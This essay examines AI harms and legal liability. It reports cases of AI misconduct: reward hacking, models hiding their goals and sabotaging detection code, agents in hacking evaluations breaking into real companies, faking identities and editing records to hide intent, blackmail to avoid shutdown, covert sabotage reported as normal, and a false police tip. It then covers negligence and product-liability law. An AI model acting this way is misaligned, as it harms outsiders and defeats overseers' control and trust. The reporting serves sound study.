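Abusive replies have a longer history. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing Chat told Kevin Roose, a columnist at *The New York Times*, that it loved him and he should leave his wife. It also threatened a student who had published its confidential instructions. Under those instructions, its replies were meant to be positive and not controversial, so the behaviour was "instructed against". Microsoft said that long conversations could confuse the model and that it sometimes reflected the user's tone in a way the company had not intended. The company limited conversations to five exchanges, and later relaxed the limit.

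Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is a more complicated case because its instructions contributed to the abuse. Grok replies publicly to posts on X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about people's surnames, as news organisations reported. It also wrote violent sexual fantasies about Will Stancil, a political commentator in Minnesota, when users asked for them.

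xAI apologised on 12 July. It attributed the posts to an update to the code around the language model, which had been live for 16 hours. The update had brought back old instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and a third to keep its replies engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to echo extremist posts and to put engagement ahead of its "core values". Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been "too eager to please".

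Somebody told Grok to risk giving offence, but as far as anyone has shown, nobody told it to praise Hitler. The antisemitic posts are "not instructed" on xAI's account, which outsiders cannot fully check, although the instruction to risk offence made them more likely. Users did request the fantasies about Stancil, so the programmed-behaviour view is correct there. It also fits an earlier episode, in May 2025, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation to make it give a particular response on a political topic.

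xAI could have foreseen the July result. Microsoft had described mirroring users' tone as a fault two years earlier, and xAI had instructed its chatbot to do it.

### When a narrow lesson spreads

Two experiments suggest that training can produce hostile behaviour without any instruction to be rude. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asked for help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about subjects unrelated to code, such as what it would do if it ruled the world.

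The researchers classified about 20% of the answers to eight selected questions as misaligned. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice to users who had only said they were bored. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, summarises the controls from the original experiment. Training on secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. The assistant's harm to someone who trusted it seems to have mattered, and training apparently strengthened something more general than a habit of writing bad code.

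Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025, describes an experiment closer to normal practice than training a chatbot on thousands of examples of sabotage. Researchers gave an experimental model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real tasks from Claude's training. According to IBTimes UK's news report on the paper, *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model's results worsened on every test of misaligned behaviour as soon as it learned to cheat, though nobody had trained it in the other behaviours those tests look for.

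When asked simple questions, such as what its goals were, the model reasoned in about half its responses that it should hide its real aims and appear harmless. When the researchers had it work on the code of their own project, it tried in 12% of attempts to sabotage the code in ways that would make cheating harder to detect.

When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, the worst of its other bad behaviour almost vanished. In both this experiment and the one with educational code, an act spread into general misconduct only when people had not permitted it. Instructions strongly affect what a model learns, but neither team had written a rule that connected bad code or cheating with hostility to people.

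The second experiment is still artificial, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating and chose tasks on which cheating was possible. A defender of the programmed-behaviour view can add that they were looking for misbehaviour. Other models have found loopholes without such help, so the cheating is realistic enough, but we can't tell from either experiment how often the other misbehaviour would follow in a commercial product. Anthropic did not consider its model dangerous, since ordinary safety tests could still detect the problem, and nobody outside the laboratory was hurt. But it found that a standard remedy, preference training on ordinary conversations, was incomplete. The model then behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks over many steps with software tools.

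## AI agents that harm outsiders during a task

An AI agent can do damage before anyone reads its output, because software carries out the agent's commands, whereas bad advice from a chatbot usually does no damage until somebody follows it.

### From a goal to a series of actions

A person starts an agent by giving it a goal in ordinary language. Software around the model then runs a loop:

1. The model receives the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
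2. It writes out some reasoning and chooses a next step, such as opening a web page or running a command.
3. The software carries out that step and adds the result to the record.
4. The model receives the longer record and chooses again, until it reports that it has finished or runs out of time.

Once a person has set the goal, an AI agent can work without further human involvement. On a long task, the record of its work may become too long for the model to process at once, and a summary then replaces it.

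Suppose a manager tells an agent to book a meeting room for twelve people on Tuesday but doesn't say what to do if every room is taken. The agent could then report the problem, try Wednesday or cancel a colleague's booking. The manager didn't rule out cancelling, because no human assistant would need to be told. The manager is relying on training to have taught the agent the same restraint, but training may have rewarded completed bookings more consistently than it penalised inconsiderate ones.

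### The four Claude incidents

Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can break into computers, because criminals might use it for that. In a common test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, testers set up the machines of a fictional company, hide a piece of text (the flag) on one of them and ask the model to retrieve it.

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, and had then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs for anything similar. It found three incidents, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), nine days after OpenAI's disclosure. In August it found a fourth, in a batch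 of runs that the first search had missed. A later search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

All four incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, an outside partner. Anthropic had told the models in their prompts that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could reach the internet because of a misconfiguration, which Anthropic attributes to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The models also ran without the filters that block hacking in the released products. The seven runs each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work.

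| Model | What happened in the exercise | What the model did to outsiders | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It settled on a route to the flag through a public software registry | It published a malicious package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used one firm's leaked credentials to enter a live database | The registry removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
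| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag, and a real company had almost the same name as the fictional one | It broke into the real company's web application, downloaded user data and, in the worst run, deleted a user's account | In the worst run, the company's system stopped responding |
| An internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | It broke into a system belonging to an unrelated company | It recognised that the company was real and stopped |
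| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its own target unreachable | It took control of an outside machine and read one person's personal information | It used up its allowance of text |

The Mythos 5 run took nearly 1,900 actions, most of which had little to do with a fictional company. The model needed an account to publish its package, and the account required an email address. It spent hundreds of actions looking for a phone number to register the email address, and at one point it looked for money to pay for the number. Anthropic thinks the 15 systems all belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. That limited the damage, but the model had no control over who installed the package.

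The early Opus 4.6 is a more sympathetic case. It identified that the exercise had become impossible and tried to abandon it, but the command for giving up failed because of a fault in Anthropic's software. It tried to give up seven more times during the run and, between attempts, looked for other ways to get the flag.

### Two explanations from the same company

In July Anthropic blamed the incidents more on how the exercises were set up and run than on the models. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic thought this conclusion was arguably reasonable. Anthropic was also encouraged that its newest model, the internal one, had stopped once it recognised a real company.

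By 9 September Anthropic thought it had been wrong to make strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It now attributed the incidents to two faults in the models. One was biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. The other was recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm.

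Much of the new evidence came from replays. Researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the record, changed something in it and watched what the model did next. In most of the longer replays, a second model simulated the results of the first model's commands, so nothing reached a real system.

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic most. Early in the run, the model reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that the internet it was using was simulated. When researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation, the copies judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the run itself, only about 1% of the model's actions were followed by reasoning that clearly reached that conclusion.

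In one set of replays, the researchers added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The model then acknowledged that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the connection led to the public internet stopped the original plan every time. Even then, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

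The replays also undermined July's good news about the internal research model. When restarted from the point where it had originally stopped, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts. However, when researchers allowed it to abandon a broken exercise without penalty, it did so every time, soon after its target shut down. It seems to have kept attacking partly because nobody had given it an acceptable way to fail.

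Opus 4.7, by contrast, usually said when asked that the company was real, but in 75% of answers it also said it had permission to be there. It had almost never asked itself who had authorised the attack. In unaltered replays it accessed the company's system 69% of the time, and evidence that the company had existed for years barely changed that rate. A notice that outsiders had no permission to enter cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of those cases involved reading rather than tampering. A direct prohibition from the operator cut it to zero.

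Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Anthropic presents this as an improvement, and it is one over Mythos 5, but Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates than either newer model (21% and 22%). Mythos 5 therefore looks more like an exception than a stage in a steady decline. All these rates are probably higher than they would be under ordinary conditions, because the automated tester was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took these actions only after reasoning that something in the situation was fake, which was true in this exercise.

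Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's behaviour to a single cause in its training, but it now thinks that leaving out one set of tasks was a mistake and probably contributed. Developers had deliberately made these tasks impossible, so the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of the model with the tasks and one without. Staff suspected that the tasks made the model lazy, employees found the version trained without them much more usable, and the safety tests showed only a small decline, so Anthropic released that version. As with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, people liked using a version with a fault that the tests did not clearly reveal.

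### Did the models simply do as they were told?

A defender of the programmed-behaviour view can reply, with good reason, that people told the models to hack a company and wrongly told them that nothing they could reach was real. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* makes roughly this argument, emphasising that no model had decided to break out and that each had acted on false information about its surroundings.

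The prompts strengthen the reply. None of them specified which systems were in scope or limited where a model could look for the flag. In July, Anthropic thought a clear statement of scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. The September replays partly support this. When researchers inserted a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of replays, but the figure fell to 40% if the model had taken three more steps since the reminder. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect because a few rounds of the model's own activity could outweigh the instruction.

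The false briefing only partly explains the models' behavior. Opus 4.7 repeatedly said that the company was real and attacked it anyway. The briefing explains even less about the behavior of OpenAI's models, which had to break through a barrier to reach the internet, whereas the Claude models found a path already open.

Even if the reply were right in every case, the view would still be wrong. A demolition crew with the wrong address on its work order can follow its instructions exactly and knock down a house that nobody wanted knocked down. The people who wrote the Claude prompts wanted an attack on a company that did not exist. Whether the model or the set-up was to blame, nobody had ordered or hoped for the harm to real companies.

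The reply is a stronger objection to the claim that the harm came from training. An ordinary misconfiguration doesn't count as a counterexample, and without this one the models could not have reached anybody. But Anthropic also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan, both with Mythos 5 and with other models. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 declined to go ahead every time, while Mythos 5 declined in only about 23% of attempts. They all had the same task, record and apparent internet access, so the difference must come from their training. The replays covered only a single next step, and the other models were continuing a record they had not produced, but the results are still good evidence that the misconfiguration made the harm possible and that the model's training made it likely.

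This makes the Mythos 5 incident the clearest counterexample so far to the programmed-behaviour view. The damage was modest, but the intrusion into a security firm's live database did harm the firm. The incident belongs in the "not instructed" grade because no one had told the model to leave outsiders alone.

### Tests with the internet left on

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a similar hacking exercise 122 times on seven models, with the developers' filters switched off, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The institute had intended its agents to use the internet, so a false statement about internet access cannot explain what they did.

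In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It created several false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

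Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to the institute, an agent with a difficult goal keeps searching for ways to reach it, and some of the ways it finds involve lying to people. The institute's own mistakes had made the goal harder. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. The institute also had not told agents to stay away from outsiders, because it was not clear that models with safety training needed that instruction. But some agents behaved this way even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

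In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the case in simulation for the institute. They edited the summary of the model's earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With more evidence, Mythos 5 became more likely to say, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but its behaviour did not change. With 16 such edits, it continued the attack in every sample. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in all but 3 of 25 replays.

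Those three replays come close to the "instructed against" grade, but the prohibition was in a summary rather than a message from the user. The gap between answers and actions appeared in more than one developer's models. Six of the seven models compared, including two of OpenAI's, frequently attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models, all Anthropic's. The seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack, but Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this was partly because it more often noticed that it might be taking a safety test.

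Nearly all of this evidence comes from organisations investigating their own tests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the outcome, although its September account was much less flattering than its first. It has engaged METR to investigate the four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks. METR has access to transcripts and to staff, who may share confidential information. The institute is also giving METR its transcripts, but none of the findings above are METR's.

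### Blackmail and sabotage in simulations

The best-known case of a misbehaving agent comes from tests in which no real person was harmed. In 2025, Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company, where it found emails suggesting that someone planned to shut it down. In one run it threatened to reveal a fictional executive's affair. The Jerusalem Post reports that blackmail and similar misconduct appeared in as many as 96% of the scenarios. Anthropic later traced the behaviour to internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, and it says that newer models no longer behave this way, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*.

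If Anthropic is right about the cause, the blackmail illustrates how training can produce conduct that nobody requested. But the executive was invented, so nobody was harmed. The scenarios in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) were also invented and harmed nobody. In one, an agent works for a research project and has objected to an experiment on ethical grounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment or its results in 11 of 20 runs. In the main example, it swapped a file so that the procedure would have no effect, then reported that everything had gone normally. Only one of the other eleven models acted covertly, in a single run. Many of the eleven interfered without permission but told the team.

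Lynch and colleagues searched for such failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found some, so they warn against reading the failure rates as a ranking of models or a forecast. Some of their other cases fit the programmed-behaviour view quite well. In one, GPT-5.5 removed the record of a suspicious payment from a company's files because the fictional founder had asked it to.

They also mention a real incident. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, widely used software for drawing charts, rejected a contribution from an autonomous agent. The agent then published an article attacking him personally, to pressure him into changing his mind. How far the case counts against the programmed-behaviour view depends on what the agent's owner had told it to do.

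### A false tip to the police

Agents have also caused trouble on real websites without any instruction to hack. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, worked around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the hacking incidents. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has nevertheless cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

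Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". When Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping. The agent that cancels a colleague's booking to get a meeting room would be doing the same.

The most widely reported case does not obviously fit that description. On 18 July Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes a false claim from the form the model submitted: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area."

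The site marked the message as spam and never forwarded it, so no detective investigated it and no innocent person came under suspicion. The police learned of it nearly twelve weeks later, on 7 October, when Anthropic notified them. In a statement reported in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police said such cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and called on technology companies to prevent their systems from sending false information to the police.

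The programmed-behaviour view is partly right about this case. Anthropic had told the model to do things on web pages, and filling in forms is one of the main things a visitor can do there. But no one at the company had asked for a false witness statement, and it is hard to imagine anyone wanting one. A spam filter happened to block the statement before it did any damage, so the case is not a counterexample. The incident was also fairly easy to foresee, because pages picked at random from the live web will sooner or later include one where a made-up answer could hurt somebody. A tester could have used copies of the pages instead.

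## Negligence and defective products

If the Philadelphia police had acted on the false tip and arrested a man who fitted the description, he could sue Anthropic for negligence, the usual ground for suing over an accident. His lawyer would argue that careful testers would have used copies of the web pages. The man would not have to show that anyone at Anthropic wanted a false witness statement.

### What a victim has to prove

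Negligence has four elements, and a victim has to prove all of them. The landlord whose boiler leaks carbon monoxide can illustrate each one.

| Element | What the tenant has to show | How the landlord might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | The landlord owed the tenant reasonable care over the boiler | The boiler belonged to the flat next door |
| Breach | A reasonable landlord would have had the boiler serviced, and this one did not | An engineer had checked it a month earlier |
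| Causation | A service would have found the fault and prevented the poisoning | The crack appeared overnight, so a service would not have helped |
| Damage | The tenant suffered a loss that the law recognises, such as an injury | The alarm went off and everyone got out unharmed |

The injury must also be closely enough related to the danger that made care necessary. If the leak drives the tenant to a hotel and she slips in the bath there, the landlord's carelessness helped to cause the fall, but a court would probably not make him pay for it.

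The table does not include the landlord's wishes. An English court explained why in Vaughan v. Menlove (1837). A farmer had stacked hay near his neighbour's cottages, and people warned him for weeks that it might catch fire. He said he would chance it. The hay ignited by itself and the cottages burned down, though nobody thought he had wanted a fire. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement and should not suffer for being less intelligent than other people. The court rejected this and compared him with a person of ordinary prudence, because a standard that varied with each person's judgement would be no standard.

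A careless company may still owe nothing if another element of negligence is missing. Facebook's delay in cutting the value of the angry emoji looks careless, since users were just as active after the cut. But someone who saw more false posts because of the delay has probably suffered no damage that a court would recognise. A parent who refused a vaccine for a child who then fell ill could show damage, but would struggle to prove that the ranking caused the decision.

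### Learned Hand's test

The best-known test of how much care is reasonable comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in United States v. Carroll Towing (1947). A barge loaded with flour had broken loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker and sunk. The man whose job was to look after it had been away for 21 hours. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly at fault for leaving it unattended, and he compared three quantities: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Someone who skips the precaution is negligent if

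B < P × L

Suppose a company could spend $2 million on a precaution, and without it there is a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. The expected loss is 0.01 × $500 million, or $5 million. The precaution costs less than that, so the company has a duty to take it. The result would be the same for any probability above 0.4%.

This calculation assumes that the precaution removes the risk entirely. Few precautions do, so the burden should be compared with the part of the expected loss that the precaution would prevent. If the $2 million precaution only reduced the chance of the accident from 1% to 0.8%, it would prevent an expected loss of $1 million, and the company could reasonably decide against it.

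Some precautions against AI accidents take almost no effort, such as telling an agent to leave outsiders alone. In Anthropic's replays, a direct prohibition stopped Opus 4.7 from entering the real company's system. Even a rare fault can also harm many people when a product has many users. If a fault seriously harms one user in ten million each week, a chatbot with 500 million weekly users will seriously harm about 50 people a week.

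People can rarely put reliable numbers on P and L, however, as Hand admitted two years later. American jurors seldom hear the formula. Judges tend to tell them to compare the defendant with a reasonably careful person, which leaves the weighing to their common sense.

### When the product is at fault

People injured by a product can often sue without proving that its maker was careless. The leading case is Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963). A man was shaping a piece of wood on a home power tool when the wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. His experts blamed inadequate screws. The Supreme Court of California held that a manufacturer is strictly liable when a defect in its product injures someone. It reasoned that manufacturers should bear the cost of such injuries because the people injured are powerless to protect themselves.

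Strict liability still requires a defect, and a kitchen knife is not defective just because it is sharp. Some defects are flaws in a single item, such as a bottle that leaves the factory with a cracked neck. But everyone who uses a particular version of a chatbot gets the same weights, so complaints about chatbots usually concern the product's design or the lack of a warning.

The same court considered defective design in Barker v. Lull Engineering (1978). A substitute operator was using a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load began to tip. He jumped off, and falling timber struck him. He argued that the loader should have had safety features such as stabilising arms and a roll bar. The court held that a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits.

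This weighing of risks against benefits is called the risk-utility test. Jurors consider how severe and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been. Hand's formula uses much the same quantities, but here jurors judge the loader rather than the people who designed it, as they would in a negligence case. In California, once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

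The leading case on failure to warn is Borel v. Fibreboard (1973). Clarence Borel had worked with asbestos insulation for 33 years and developed fatal lung disease. A federal appeals court upheld a verdict against manufacturers that had not adequately warned workers like him. The court expected manufacturers to know their products as well as an expert would, and to test them and keep up with research. A company therefore gains little legal protection by choosing not to look for dangers.

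### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury applied the law of negligence to social media. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, said that she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, settled with her before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as the defendants.

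Section 230, an American law, shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so suing over the posts and videos themselves would have been difficult. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), her lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video without a click. Lawyers for both companies repeatedly questioned whether the evidence was really about content. YouTube also argued that it was not a social media platform.

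Judge Carolyn Kuhl had dismissed the product-liability claims in 2023, so the plaintiff had to show that the companies had been careless. The jury found that negligence by both companies was a substantial factor in harming her. The substantial-factor test is California's usual test of causation, and a plaintiff can meet it even if other things contributed to the harm.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. California allows punitive damages only if the plaintiff proves malice, oppression or fraud, and malice can include a conscious disregard for other people's safety. The jury evidently thought the companies had been worse than careless, but it did not need to find that anyone wanted Kaley to fall ill.

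In early June, Kuhl denied Meta's and YouTube's motions for a new trial. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July, and Section 230 is likely to be one of their main arguments.

A defender of the programmed-behaviour view can fairly point out that people at these companies chose autoplay and wanted users to keep watching, so the case is a poor example of a machine doing something unexpected. But wanting a teenager to watch another video is different from wanting her to become depressed, and the verdict did not depend on equating the two.

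The verdict binds only the parties, but lawyers will use it to estimate the value of thousands of similar claims. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that the next two teenagers chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims. Meta then settled with both plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, settling with one after jury selection had begun. At the end of October, that trial was expected to continue against Snap alone.

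### Meta's settlement with the states

In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by 47 states. The agreement ended a federal trial in Oakland in its second week. Ortutay and Chan (2026) report in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta put the total at $18 billion, apparently because it included a large award for Texas. The states will receive about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar safety measures and together pay the same amount.

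Meta also agreed to change its products. According to *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (Ruwitch, 2026), users under 18 would have a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent could lift. They could also choose a feed without algorithmic personalisation. An independent auditor would check Meta's compliance. The agreement needed approval from the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers.

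The settlement does not prove that Meta was negligent. Meta had denied the allegations in court, and the trial ended before the jury could decide whether they were true. The states also focused less on negligence than on accusations that Meta had misled the public about the dangers of its apps and collected data on children under 13 without their parents' consent.

A company may also settle a case it expects to win. Meta said in a court filing that the penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that figure unlikely, if not impossible, but even a 1.2% chance of losing that much has an expected cost of about $17 billion. The settlement is therefore better evidence of the risk Meta was willing to take than of what it had done. It also sets no precedent for other victims to rely on, though it may help teenagers more than a verdict that only awarded money.

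### The chatbot death cases

The lawsuits over chatbots make more serious allegations, and no trial has tested most of them. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She alleged that the app's design had made him dependent on one of its characters. The company replied that the Constitution protects a chatbot's words as speech.

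In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She was not prepared to rule at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design rather than the ideas it expressed. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, describes this distinction between design and content, with default settings and missing safeguards as examples of design. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

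The best-known case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to kill himself. Their *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) alleges design defect and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. If a court decided that ChatGPT was not a product, the parents would lose the strict-liability claims but might keep a negligence claim.

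The parents' lawsuit uses both tests from the loader case. They argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). They also say that a safer design was available. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material and, on the parents' account, chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. If that is right, OpenAI will find it hard to argue that such a block was impossible. It could still argue that ending those conversations would leave some users without help.

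OpenAI's main defence is that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, which it said in a November 2025 filing is shown by his full chat history. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports its claim that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also says he told the chatbot that he had suicidal thoughts for several years before using it. Earlier suicidal thoughts would make it harder to prove that ChatGPT caused his death, but would not rule it out, because something can be a substantial factor in the death of a person who was already at risk.

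Seven more lawsuits followed in November 2025, alleging that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI has admitted that its launch tests for the April 2025 update did not measure sycophancy. That admission may help the plaintiffs show carelessness, but they still have to show that the fault caused each injury.

Other cases involve people who never used the chatbot. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Families of people killed or injured in a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, are also suing. They claim that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and did not alert the authorities, according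 to Michigan Public (2026).

| Case | Who died or suffered harm | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia v. Character Technologies | A 14-year-old user | Most claims went ahead in May 2025, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026 |
| Raine v. OpenAI | A 16-year-old user | One of the coordinated cases in San Francisco |
| Seven suits of November 2025 | Seven users, four of whom died by suicide | Among the coordinated cases |
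| First County Bank v. OpenAI | Suzanne Adams | Among the coordinated cases |
| Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation | Stein-Erik Soelberg | Continuing separately in federal court |
| Tumbler Ridge suits | Victims of the shooting | Filed in federal court in San Francisco in April 2026 |
| Habib v. OpenAI | A 15-year-old user in Lebanon | Filed in October 2026 and now among the coordinated cases |

One judge manages the coordinated cases. A February 2026 order in the California Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brought together twelve of them, and the number has since grown to 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported on 1 December that the families were still finding out whether they could hold OpenAI legally responsible.

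In April 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the Soelberg lawsuit in favor of a state case brought by the estate of Soelberg's mother. The Daily Journal (2026) reports that the judge doubted that the state case would settle every issue in the federal one. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

Courts disagree on that question even for social media. Kuhl dismissed the product claims in her court, while a federal court in California judged whether a platform is a product by how it functions rather than whether it is tangible, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* argues that California should treat platform features as products, continuing its long record of adapting consumer protection to new technology. The case for treating chatbots as products seems stronger, because a platform's owner can argue that someone else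 wrote the harmful post, while a chatbot's developer trained the system that wrote the reply.

State governments have mostly relied on claims of deception instead. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) notes that, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Iowa added a separate claim about the company's tests of autonomous agents. A claim of deception depends on what a company told the public, so the states may not have to prove why a model behaved as it did.

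### Could anyone have foreseen it?

A company whose system does something strange may argue that nobody could have foreseen it. OpenAI made a similar argument after a woman sued it over the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack.

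The defence has some force. Foreseeability, meaning whether a reasonable person could have anticipated the kind of harm that occurred, matters to duty, breach and causation. Without this limit, a developer could owe compensation for any consequence of what its chatbot wrote. No engineer at Anthropic could have guessed that Mythos 5 would spend hundreds of actions looking for a phone number.

Courts do not usually require a defendant to have foreseen the exact sequence of events, though. In Hughes v. Lord Advocate (1963), Post Office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole under a tent, surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys went in, and one of the lamps fell down the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, badly burning one of the boys. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still found for the boy. It was foreseeable that a child could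 be burned by an unattended lamp, and it did not matter that the burns came about in an unusual way.

By the same reasoning, Anthropic needed to foresee only that a model ordered to hack a company might damage a real one if it could reach the internet, which is why such tests are isolated. It did not need to predict the search for a phone number.

Liability depends heavily on how broadly a court describes the harm. In Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing (1964), a worker accidentally knocked a cover into a vat of extremely hot liquid. It caused no harmful splash, but a minute or two later a previously unknown chemical reaction threw the liquid over another worker. The English Court of Appeal accepted that burns from a splash were foreseeable but treated the eruption as a different kind of accident, so the employer did not have to pay. If the court had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid",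 the injured man might well have won.

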